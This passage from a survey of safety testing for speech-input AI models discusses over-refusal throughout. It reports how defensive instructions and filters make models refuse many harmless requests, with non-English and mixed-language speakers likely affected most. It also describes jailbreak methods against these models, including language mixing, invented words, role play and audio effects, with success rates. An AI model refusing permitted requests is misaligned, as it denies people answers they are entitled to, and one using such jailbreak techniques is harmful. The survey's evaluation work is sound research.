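|---|---|---|---|
| Single languages | 16.4% | 23.6% | 7.2 points |
| English-mixed pairs | 17.0% | 24.8% | 7.8 points |
| Non-English pairs | 20.9% | 25.5% | 4.6 points |

Mixing languages and adding invented words may partly exploit the same weakness. If both make a dangerous term harder to recognise, the second change would add less once the first has been made. But the increase could also be smaller because more of the mixed requests became too confusing to answer.

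Ceccatelli and colleagues propose that models stop recognising the dangerous terms. But refusal cannot depend on these terms alone, because even Voxtral refused far more harmful requests than harmless ones on the same topics. More likely, models respond to dangerous terms in familiar kinds of sentence, and an unfamiliar context weakens that response.

Other explanations also fit the data. The added words could make the neighbouring words harder to hear. Some of the increase could also come from labelling errors by the judge. The researchers spot-checked about a tenth of the judge's labels, but they measured its agreement with human raters only at the lowest density, where it was 83.3%.

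An experiment could place the same number of invented words far from the harmful terms to test whether their position matters or only the strangeness of the sentence. Submitting the altered requests as text would rule out mishearing, and adding invented words to harmless requests would show how much they reduce comprehension.

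## Safety testing of speech models outside English

Developers could test for differences between languages and accents before releasing a model, but few publish such tests. Savoldi and colleagues surveyed 38 models that accept speech and follow instructions, taking the latest version from each model family. They searched technical reports, papers and model cards (summaries that developers publish with a model) for terms such as "toxicity", "jailbreak" and "red teaming" (having people try to make a model misbehave). Only 11 models had a documented safety evaluation that named the languages tested. Eight of those evaluations covered only English, so three models (8% of the 38) had a documented evaluation in another language.

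Three more models had safety tests in unspecified languages. The survey covers only tests that outsiders can check, and developers may run others that they never publish.

### The three models with tests in other languages

Savoldi and colleagues are probably too generous in crediting Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal with the broadest coverage, eight languages with speech input. Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), which also covers the multimodal model, gives the share of harmful replies by language only for typed conversations, where it ranged from 4% in English to 6.5% in Chinese. For spoken prompts, the report gives only an average across four types of harm, which was 3.25%, compared with 1% for GPT-4o.

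Microsoft compared Phi-4-Multimodal's speech recognition across age and gender groups in ten regional settings, including British and American English and Mexican and European Spanish. No group had a far higher word error rate than its region's average, but this test did not measure refusal. An independent red team within Microsoft found that persuasion tended to work on the model mostly in French and Italian, but the report gives no rates. Phi-4-Multimodal had the second-highest share of unsafe replies in the RedVox tests, so fuller documentation does not mean that a model is safer.

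The second model is SeaLLMs-Audio, from Alibaba's DAMO Academy. In *SeaLLMs-Audio*, Liu, Aljunied and colleagues (2025) had professional linguists write ten safety items each in English, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. Some items concern harms specific to one country. The typed instruction looks harmless without the audio, so a model can recognise the danger only if it understands the recording. The paper specifies human voices for its medical questions but not for its safety items.

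Native speakers rated the replies from 1 to 5. SeaLLMs-Audio averaged 2.0 on safety, and the best of the five models, MERaLiON-2, averaged 2.5. An automatic judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave its highest safety score to Qwen2.5-Omni, which the human raters ranked third. The paper does not split the safety scores by language. Ten items would be too few for a useful comparison, because if a model refused five of ten requests, the 95% interval for its refusal rate would run from 24% to 76%.

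The third model, Raon-Speech, comes from the South Korean games company KRAFTON, whose *Raon-Speech Technical Report* (2026) has an appendix of Korean results. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026), also from KRAFTON, describes Korean speech tests that include a translation of AdvBench. The researchers played synthetic speech to eight models and counted refusals with a fixed set of rules.

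MiniCPM-o 4.5 refused 98.9% of the harmful requests in English and 48.5% in Korean. Audio Flamingo 3 refused 48.7% in English and 5.7% in Korean. Qwen2.5-Omni and Raon-Speech did much better in Korean, refusing 95.9% and 87.3%. Of the three models with tests outside English, only Raon-Speech has a published refusal rate for harmful speech in a named language other than English.

The drops in refusals by MiniCPM-o and Audio Flamingo 3 are far larger than the gaps in jailbreak success between English and other European languages, but refusal and jailbreak success are different measures. The rules only detect refusals, so a deflection counts the same as harmful help. On the whole test set, most of which is harmless, MiniCPM-o's score fell from 76.1 to 39.5 in Korean and Audio Flamingo 3's from 41.6 to 18.8. Many of the missing refusals may therefore be replies to misunderstood requests. A judge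 with a separate label for deflections could show whether they are.

### Voice products from the largest companies

OpenAI's 2024 testing of GPT-4o was unusually broad. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company recruited more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them. Thirty of them worked with an early version that took audio, and 65 with later ones. The testers may not have tried harmful requests in all 45 languages.

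OpenAI used text-to-speech software to turn its existing text tests into spoken ones and tested GPT-4o with a range of regional accents. It warned that tests with synthetic speech might miss the effects of intonation, background noise and people talking over each other.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers the voice models introduced in ChatGPT in July 2026. One set of tests uses recordings from users who had agreed to share them, and another uses synthetic speech. The table compares the larger GPT-Live model with its predecessor in four categories. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1.

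| Category | Real users: old model | Real users: new model | Synthetic: old model | Synthetic: new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

OpenAI built the real-user tests around cases that the older models had handled badly, which makes a new model look better by comparison. The real-user and synthetic-voice tests also contain different requests, so the table cannot show whether real voices are harder for the model.

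Recordings from real users probably include many accents, but the card doesn't report results by accent or language. OpenAI writes that it transcribed the recordings and then generated the replies, so it is unclear whether the model received the audio. If it received only transcripts, the test could detect an effect of accent only through transcription errors. The card also mentions red teamers working "across languages" without naming the languages.

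For other commercial products, the survey by Savoldi and colleagues found even less:

- **OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2:** evidence of safety training, but no documented safety tests. OpenAI released it in May 2026 together with a translation model that, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Realtime-2 and two new voice API models* (2026), accepts more than 70 languages.
- **Google's Gemini 3:** automatic and manual safety tests on text and images, with no languages specified and no speech. The entry for Google's open model Gemma 4 is the same.
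- **Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic:** automatic and manual safety tests, with neither the languages nor the type of input specified.
- **xAI's Grok Voice Agent:** no documented safety training or tests.

### Government and industry exercises

Government institutes have jointly tested models in several languages, but apparently never with speech. In late 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, a text model. One of the pilot's benchmarks covered fourteen languages, but it measured general knowledge and reasoning rather than safety.

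The network, since renamed, described its second exercise in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). Participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and tested safeguards in five categories. According to a summary by South Korea's AI safety institute (Korea AISI), the models were Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, which both take text input.

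*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, summarises results in which protection against jailbreaks was consistently the weakest safeguard, especially outside English. Automatic judges also differed substantially from human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Most speech studies rely on automatic judges, so a future test of spoken Telugu or Yoruba would need to check its judge against human labels in that language.

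The network's third exercise, on AI agents (2026), covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. In a separate event, Singapore brought together more than 350 people from nine Asian countries to look for stereotypes in language models' replies, and they elicited over 1,000 in regional languages. The Frontier Model Forum's account of that event does not mention speech either.

The forum recommends that multilingual safety tests include audio, but its worked examples use images. It also describes AILuminate, a set of safety tests from the industry consortium MLCommons. AILuminate covers text and images in English, French and Chinese, and MLCommons plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese.

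### Recording people who read harmful requests

Testing a model's safety with human voices requires people to record harmful speech. To build RedVox, Savoldi and colleagues recruited 52 unpaid volunteers, all researchers, from seven institutions in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The team gave them 350 requests about crime, weapons, drugs, sexual content and self-harm, and 181 stereotypes, all from public text collections, so that nobody had to invent harmful content.

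Each volunteer received 30 to 40 items and could skip any of them. Volunteers used a custom web page to read the harmful part of each item aloud, type a follow-up question and correct mistakes in the machine translations. The organisers recommended short sessions with regular breaks. After removing 32 recordings with no detectable speech, the organisers had about 135 minutes of human voices.

The researchers treated the recordings as personal data under EU law and asked separately for consent to publish them, so volunteers could take part without releasing their voices. Only half agreed to publication, and the losses were uneven. The last column of the table includes the typed requests each volunteer prepared.

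| Language | Speakers recorded | Speakers released | Share of requests released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 9 | 7 | 80% |
| English | 18 | 10 | 66% |
| German | 10 | 4 | 47% |
| French | 8 | 3 | 43% |
| Spanish | 8 | 3 | 34% |

With three public voices each, the Spanish and French recordings cannot support a comparison of regional accents within either language.

A questionnaire after the recordings suggests why so many people refused. On a scale from 1 to 5, average comfort was at least 4 for writing or releasing text, even when the text was harmful. It was much lower for voice, and 61.5% said they were uncomfortable or very uncomfortable releasing recordings of themselves saying harmful things. Savoldi and colleagues do not state how many volunteers answered, but all their percentages are consistent with 39 respondents.

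Volunteers who recorded harmful requests were uncomfortable partly because they had to say the words aloud. When asked whether saying a harmful request made them feel more personally responsible than writing it, 56.4% answered yes and another 23.1% answered probably. Privacy was the other main concern. 43.6% worried that someone could identify their voice, and 17.9% said they probably did. A published clip can circulate without any sign that the speaker was reading a script for safety research. Some volunteers also had trouble finding a private place to record.

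These volunteers work on speech technology or AI safety and had already agreed to take part, so members of the public might be even less willing. Recruiting from the public would matter most for accents and languages that are rare among researchers.

Almost half of the respondents (48.7%) wanted technology that disguises the voice. This could persuade more people to release recordings, but it might also alter the accent under test. Savoldi and colleagues suggest another solution, a platform where developers submit models for testing and the recordings stay private. The platform would have let them use all 52 voices, but they lacked the long-term funding to run it.

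### What synthetic voices can replace

Researchers who use synthetic voices don't need anyone to record harmful requests, can publish the clips without exposing a volunteer, and can produce far more material. Kim and colleagues made more than 10,000 spoken Korean test items, most of them harmless, using software that imitated male and female reference recordings.

The text of the Korean items still needed careful work. Korean has two sets of numerals, and the right one depends on what the speaker is counting, so software that reads a number wrongly can change the question. Some English tasks, such as answering in capital letters, have no Korean equivalent. Kim and colleagues rejected 5.4% of the original items. Bilingual reviewers then checked a sample of the finished Korean tests. Both judged 91.2% of the items answerable, and faults in the synthetic speech affected only 1.1%.

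Clear audio is not necessarily representative, however. Kim and colleagues synthesised a clip again if Whisper's transcript of it contained too many errors. As in *VoxSafeBench*, this filter also removes speech that a recogniser transcribes poorly, and some failures to refuse may occur on that kind of speech. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic clips do not cover the full variety of natural speech. People hesitate, correct themselves and talk over background noise, and two people from the same town can sound quite different.

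Synthetic voices may be good enough for estimating a model's average jailbreak success rate, since human voices produced almost the same average in tests by Peng and colleagues. Synthetic speech is less dependable for accents, because foreign-language voices can mispronounce English. To check for this, researchers could have a few people with each accent record some of the same requests. Similar replies to the human and synthetic versions would make the larger synthetic set more credible. Recording only some of the requests would also leave people with far fewer harmful sentences to read.

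## Defences and what they cost ordinary speakers

Developers can defend a speech model by filtering the audio or its transcript, adding a written instruction to be more careful, training the model further to refuse harmful requests more reliably, or checking its replies with a second filter. Any of these defences can also block harmless requests. In tests, several sharply reduced harmful replies but often caused many more needless refusals. Researchers rarely checked whether some speakers got more of those refusals than others.

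### Filters on audio and transcripts

*VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that works directly on audio. Whisper's encoder turns a clip into vectors, the filter averages them, and a small classifier estimates how likely the clip is to be malicious. In the paper's own test, the filter missed 7 of 300 malicious clips and wrongly flagged 1 of 647 harmless ones. The wrongly flagged clip contained a non-native accent and two people talking at once.

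The overall false alarm rate is low, but a single false alarm is too little evidence to tell whether there is a bias against non-native speakers. If non-native speakers had recorded 20 of the harmless clips, one error among those would mean a false alarm rate of 5% for them. Ranjan and colleagues did not document the accents in their data, which is English speech that voice actors recorded in studios.

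Feng and colleagues placed this filter in front of ten open models. In a separate test, they gave the models a defensive instruction instead. The table shows average jailbreak success rates and, in the last row, over-refusal in plain English speech.

| Spoken request | No defence | Audio filter | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Explicit jailbreak wording | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
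| Story or role play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Harmful request among harmless content | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| 20 versions, sound only | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| 20 versions, language and voice | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Average of the six rows above | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

The filter worked best on explicit jailbreak wording, which resembles the attacks in its training data. It barely changed the success rate for clips that varied in language and voice. Most of those clips were not in English, and the filter was trained only on English.

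However, the filter may have blocked more of those clips than the small change suggests, because a request counted as a success if any of its 20 versions worked. If three versions of a request work and the filter has an even chance of blocking each one, it would block all three only one time in eight, so the request would still succeed 87.5% of the time. The share of clips that the filter blocked in each language would be a better measure.

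False alarms were also far more common than in the filter's own test. Over-refusal rose from 17.1% to 30.7%, so the filter must have blocked at least 14 of the 100 harmless requests. The filter's own test used everyday requests such as setting a timer, while the harmless requests in JailbreakBench concern sensitive topics.

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) combines a sound filter with a transcript filter. Whisper transcribes the speech, and a classifier checks the text. The researchers trained the classifier only on English, turning some of the text into speech and back so that the training data included realistic transcription errors. This training improved the classifier in all 17 languages they tested. Its F1 score combines missed harm and false alarms in one number, so it cannot show whether speakers of some languages would get more needless blocks.

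Kang and colleagues did test the complete system on synthetic speech in those languages, where its accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 35.7% for Gemini 3. But a clip counted as correct only if the system identified both the risky content and the risky voice, such as a child's or a celebrity's, so the gap is weak evidence of how well the system detects harmful requests across languages. Some of the figures also conflict. On another set of clips, the paper reports 79.0% accuracy for the voice part alone and 89.0% for both parts together, but the combined figure can't be higher than the voice figure.

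The filter's use of voice could itself be unfair. If the filter mistakes an adult for a child, it could apply stricter rules to that person than to someone else who says the same words. Kang and colleagues call for research on the fairness and privacy of detecting speaker attributes.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested text filters in ten African languages, including Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. Nearly half of the specialised filters had an F1 score of 53.1% or less. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harm, while the other specialised filters tended to flag harmless requests. Depending on the filter, speakers of these languages could therefore get too little protection or have too many harmless requests blocked.

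Azime and colleagues also trained a 270-million-parameter filter that performs about as well as a 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma. It needs little compute but still works better in English. They tested it only on typed text. In a voice product it would receive transcripts, which contain many more errors in languages with little recorded speech.

### Instructions to the model

A defensive instruction needs no new training and can be used with any model that accepts one. Roh and colleagues wrote an instruction with three examples of unsafe questions and safe replies, and translated it into the language of the audio. They tested it on German and Italian speech with the guitar reverberation, in the four models that accept such instructions.

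| Model | German before | German after | Italian before | Italian after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox | 47.8% | 30.4% | 39.3% | 19.4% |
| MERaLiON | 44.7% | 30.5% | 31.3% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 57.8% | 52.3% | 50.2% | 44.3% |
| MiniCPM-o | 22.9% | 25.4% | 47.1% | 48.1% |

With the defensive instruction, jailbreak success fell in three models and rose slightly in MiniCPM-o, though chance could explain the rise. In their discussion, Roh and colleagues report a fall of 19.9 points in Italian for Qwen2-Audio, but that figure is for Ultravox. Even with the instruction, every German rate stayed well above the same model's rate on clean German speech. They did not report how the instruction affected harmless requests or accented English.

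Ceccatelli and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off. They instructed models to answer clear requests directly. If a request contained several languages, non-English content, noise or unclear wording, the model had to reconstruct it silently in English and consider its intent before replying. They also told models not to refuse merely because a topic was sensitive. The table shows averages over all single-language and mixed speech.

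| Model | Harmful requests complied with: before | After | Harmless requests answered: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 7.7% | 75.8% | 32.0% |
| Gemma 3n | 8.2% | 3.1% | 44.2% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 8.6% | 3.3% | 74.9% | 14.1% |
| GPT-4o | 11.1% | 9.7% | 83.8% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 12.1% | 6.7% | 72.9% | 19.3% |
| SALMONN | 17.7% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 19.1% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 25.4% | 21.8% | 45.7% | 20.9% |
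| Gemma 4 | 29.2% | 7.7% | 74.0% | 22.3% |
| Voxtral | 48.3% | 21.8% | 83.4% | 22.0% |
| Mean | 18.4% | 12.5% | 63.9% | 19.0% |

With the instruction, Voxtral had the largest fall in harmful compliance, 26.5 points, but the share of harmless requests it answered fell by 61.4 points. GPT-4o's harmful compliance fell by only 1.4 points, while its refusal rate for harmless requests rose by 78.5 points to 89.3%, about the same as its rate for harmful ones (88.2%).

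Gemini 2.5 Pro and SALMONN complied with more harmful requests and also answered fewer harmless ones. Most of Gemini's lost answers became deflections, which rose from about 3% to 28% of its replies to harmless requests. Silently reconstructing a sentence may have led the model to answer a different question.

The instruction helped more when the researchers inserted invented words near the harmful terms. At the highest density of invented words, it reduced mean harmful compliance from 24.6% to 15.2%. On the same altered speech, it reduced GPT-4o's harmful compliance from 21.1% to 14.6%. The instruction looks ineffective in GPT-4o when Ceccatelli and colleagues compare the defended result with requests that contain no invented words.

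The defensive instruction that Feng and colleagues tested reduced the average jailbreak success rate from 24.5% to 6.4%, much more than their audio filter did, but it also raised over-refusal from 17.1% to 46.1%. With the instruction, the number of plain requests (harmful and harmless) that all ten models answered fell from 23 of 200 to two.

Even with the defensive instruction, models remained vulnerable to attacks that varied language and voice. These attacks succeeded more than four times as often as those that changed only the sound of English clips, compared with about twice as often without a defence.

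### Safety training in more languages

Refusal transfers weakly from English to other languages, and training can target this weakness. For *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built a collection of more than a million typed prompts for this purpose. They replaced the harmful words in English requests with labelled gaps, translated the rest of the sentence and filled the gaps with words in the new language. They used harmful words to make requests the model should refuse, and harmless words in the same sentence to make requests it should answer. Some prompts also name local groups, places or events.

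The researchers trained models on suitable replies and then on preferences between replies. They trained in 44 languages and tested the models on separate requests in 60.

| Model | Unsafe replies | Harmless requests refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% to 1.4% | 10.3% to 6.3% | 63.3% to 51.4% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3% to 1.3% | 23.2% to 6.0% | 80.2% to 72.4% |
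| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% to 2.9% | 2.7% to 19.8% | 83.0% to 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% to 2.0% | 4.5% to 5.3% | 84.0% to 68.5% |

Unlike the instructions in the speech tests, this training sometimes reduced both over-refusal and help with harmful requests. Both Apertus models improved on both measures, while Olmo became much more likely to refuse harmless requests. Every model became somewhat worse at mathematics. Results improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those it included, so a developer may not need examples in every language.

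Human raters who checked a sample of the prompts agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. Some of the requests counted as over-refused may therefore be ones that speakers of the language would also consider harmful.

Azime and colleagues trained models on safe and unsafe requests in African languages. For Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model, the F1 score for separating the two kinds of request rose from 75.5% to 86.8%. Before training, its replies were often harmless only because they were incomplete or incoherent. Afterwards, it more often refused properly or redirected the user. Another model, AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, improved mainly on English translations of the requests.

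Neither training study tested speech, but their methods could still help audio language models, because refusal in such models depends largely on the underlying text model. However, text training can't restore a word that the audio encoder missed, and its effect on spoken requests is hard to predict. In the 2026 fine-tuning study by Roh and colleagues, text training strengthened refusal in one model and weakened it in another. Ceccatelli and colleagues recommend safety training on non-English and mixed speech, but they tested only the instruction, not the training.

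### Filters on replies

A filter on the written reply has an advantage for people with accents because it never receives their voice. It treats two speakers alike if they get the same reply. It can also block a harmful reply whether the request was in German, in a Kenyan accent or in a mixture of languages, as long as it can recognise the harm in the reply.

The language of the reply still affects how well a reply filter works. Llama Guard 3, a common choice, supports eight languages and made uneven errors when Roh and colleagues used it as a judge. Filters that miss harm or flag harmless requests in African languages may make similar mistakes on replies, although Azime and colleagues tested those filters only on requests. A reply filter also can't help a speaker the model has misunderstood, because an irrelevant but harmless answer passes the check.

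The AudioGuard benchmark includes generated speech as well as user speech, so it covers systems that check a synthetic voice before anyone hears it. None of these studies put a filter behind an audio language model and compared the filter's false alarms across users' accents or languages.

### Who gets the needless refusals

The instruction to reconstruct requests in English treats code-switching and non-English speech as potential problems, alongside noise and unclear wording. Under it, the model answers a clear request in English directly but puts a clear request in Italian through an extra check. Of the 15 language conditions in SpeechJBB, 14 contain non-English speech. Ceccatelli and colleagues published only averages for the defended models, so their results do not show how much of the over-refusal affected English.

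Even without a defence, some models refuse harmless requests more often when the speech mixes languages. Voxtral refused 2.0% of harmless requests in single languages, 4.0% in English-mixed pairs and 13.7% in non-English pairs. Gemma 4's rate rose from 12.0% in single languages to 18.5% in non-English pairs. GPT-4o's rate fell slightly, from 11.6% to 10.2%, so mixing languages doesn't always increase refusals.

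An attacker can try many voices and languages and needs only one to work, while ordinary speakers can't easily drop an accent, and someone who speaks only Yoruba can't rephrase a question in English. A defence that blocks most unfamiliar speech may therefore inconvenience these speakers every day and still fail against a persistent attacker.

The balance gets worse when harmful requests are rare. Across the nine models in SpeechJBB, the instruction reduced harmful compliance by 5.9 percentage points and harmless answers by 44.9. If a share h of requests is harmful, then

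harmless answers lost per harmful answer prevented = [(1 − h) / h] × (44.9 / 5.9)

The result is about 8 with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and more than 750 if 1% of requests are harmful. The harmless requests in this test resemble the harmful ones, so people asking for recipes or train times would probably lose far fewer answers. People asking about medicines, security or crime could lose many.

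Feng and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that safety may vary with accent, language, age and gender, but they measured over-refusal only on plain English speech. The 46.1% over-refusal rate they report for the defensive instruction could be higher or lower for speakers with other accents or languages.

### A test that would detect unequal refusals

A fair test would give each group the same harmful and harmless requests, with and without the defence. For each group, researchers could then calculate how much more the defence raised over-refusal than it did in a reference group, such as speakers of American English:

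extra over-refusal = (after − before, in the group) − (after − before, in the reference group)

Suppose a defence raises over-refusal from 10% to 15% in American English and from 12% to 40% in German–Italian speech. The increase is 23 percentage points larger for German–Italian speakers, but an average over both groups would hide that difference. Evaluators should also report harmful compliance separately for each group, since a group could get more refusals and no additional protection.

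Parts of this design already exist. RedVox, from Savoldi and colleagues, uses real voices and labels replies that were safe by accident, but it has no harmless requests. SpeechJBB includes matched harmful and harmless requests, with only one synthetic voice. AfriGuard has two safe and two unsafe prompts for each local scenario, so the topic stays similar while the intent changes.

Separating the effects of accent and language would require several people with each accent to read the same English sentences, and bilingual speakers to record each request in both languages and in a mixture of the two. Typed versions would show whether a refusal depends on the wording alone. The set of harmless requests should include everyday requests as well as sensitive ones, and speakers of each language should check that they are harmless.

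The labels must separate refusals, deflections and useful answers. Otherwise, a defence that makes replies incoherent could appear to cause no over-refusal. Automatic labelling may also need a different tool for each language. Azime and colleagues trained a refusal detector that achieved an F1 score above 90% in African languages, while an existing multilingual detector scored below 70%.

The test also needs about 200 harmless requests per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between over-refusal rates of 10% and 20%, assuming independent replies. Comparing how much over-refusal changes after a defence is added may take more. Recordings for measuring over-refusal should be easier to collect than those for RedVox, because they contain only harmless speech.
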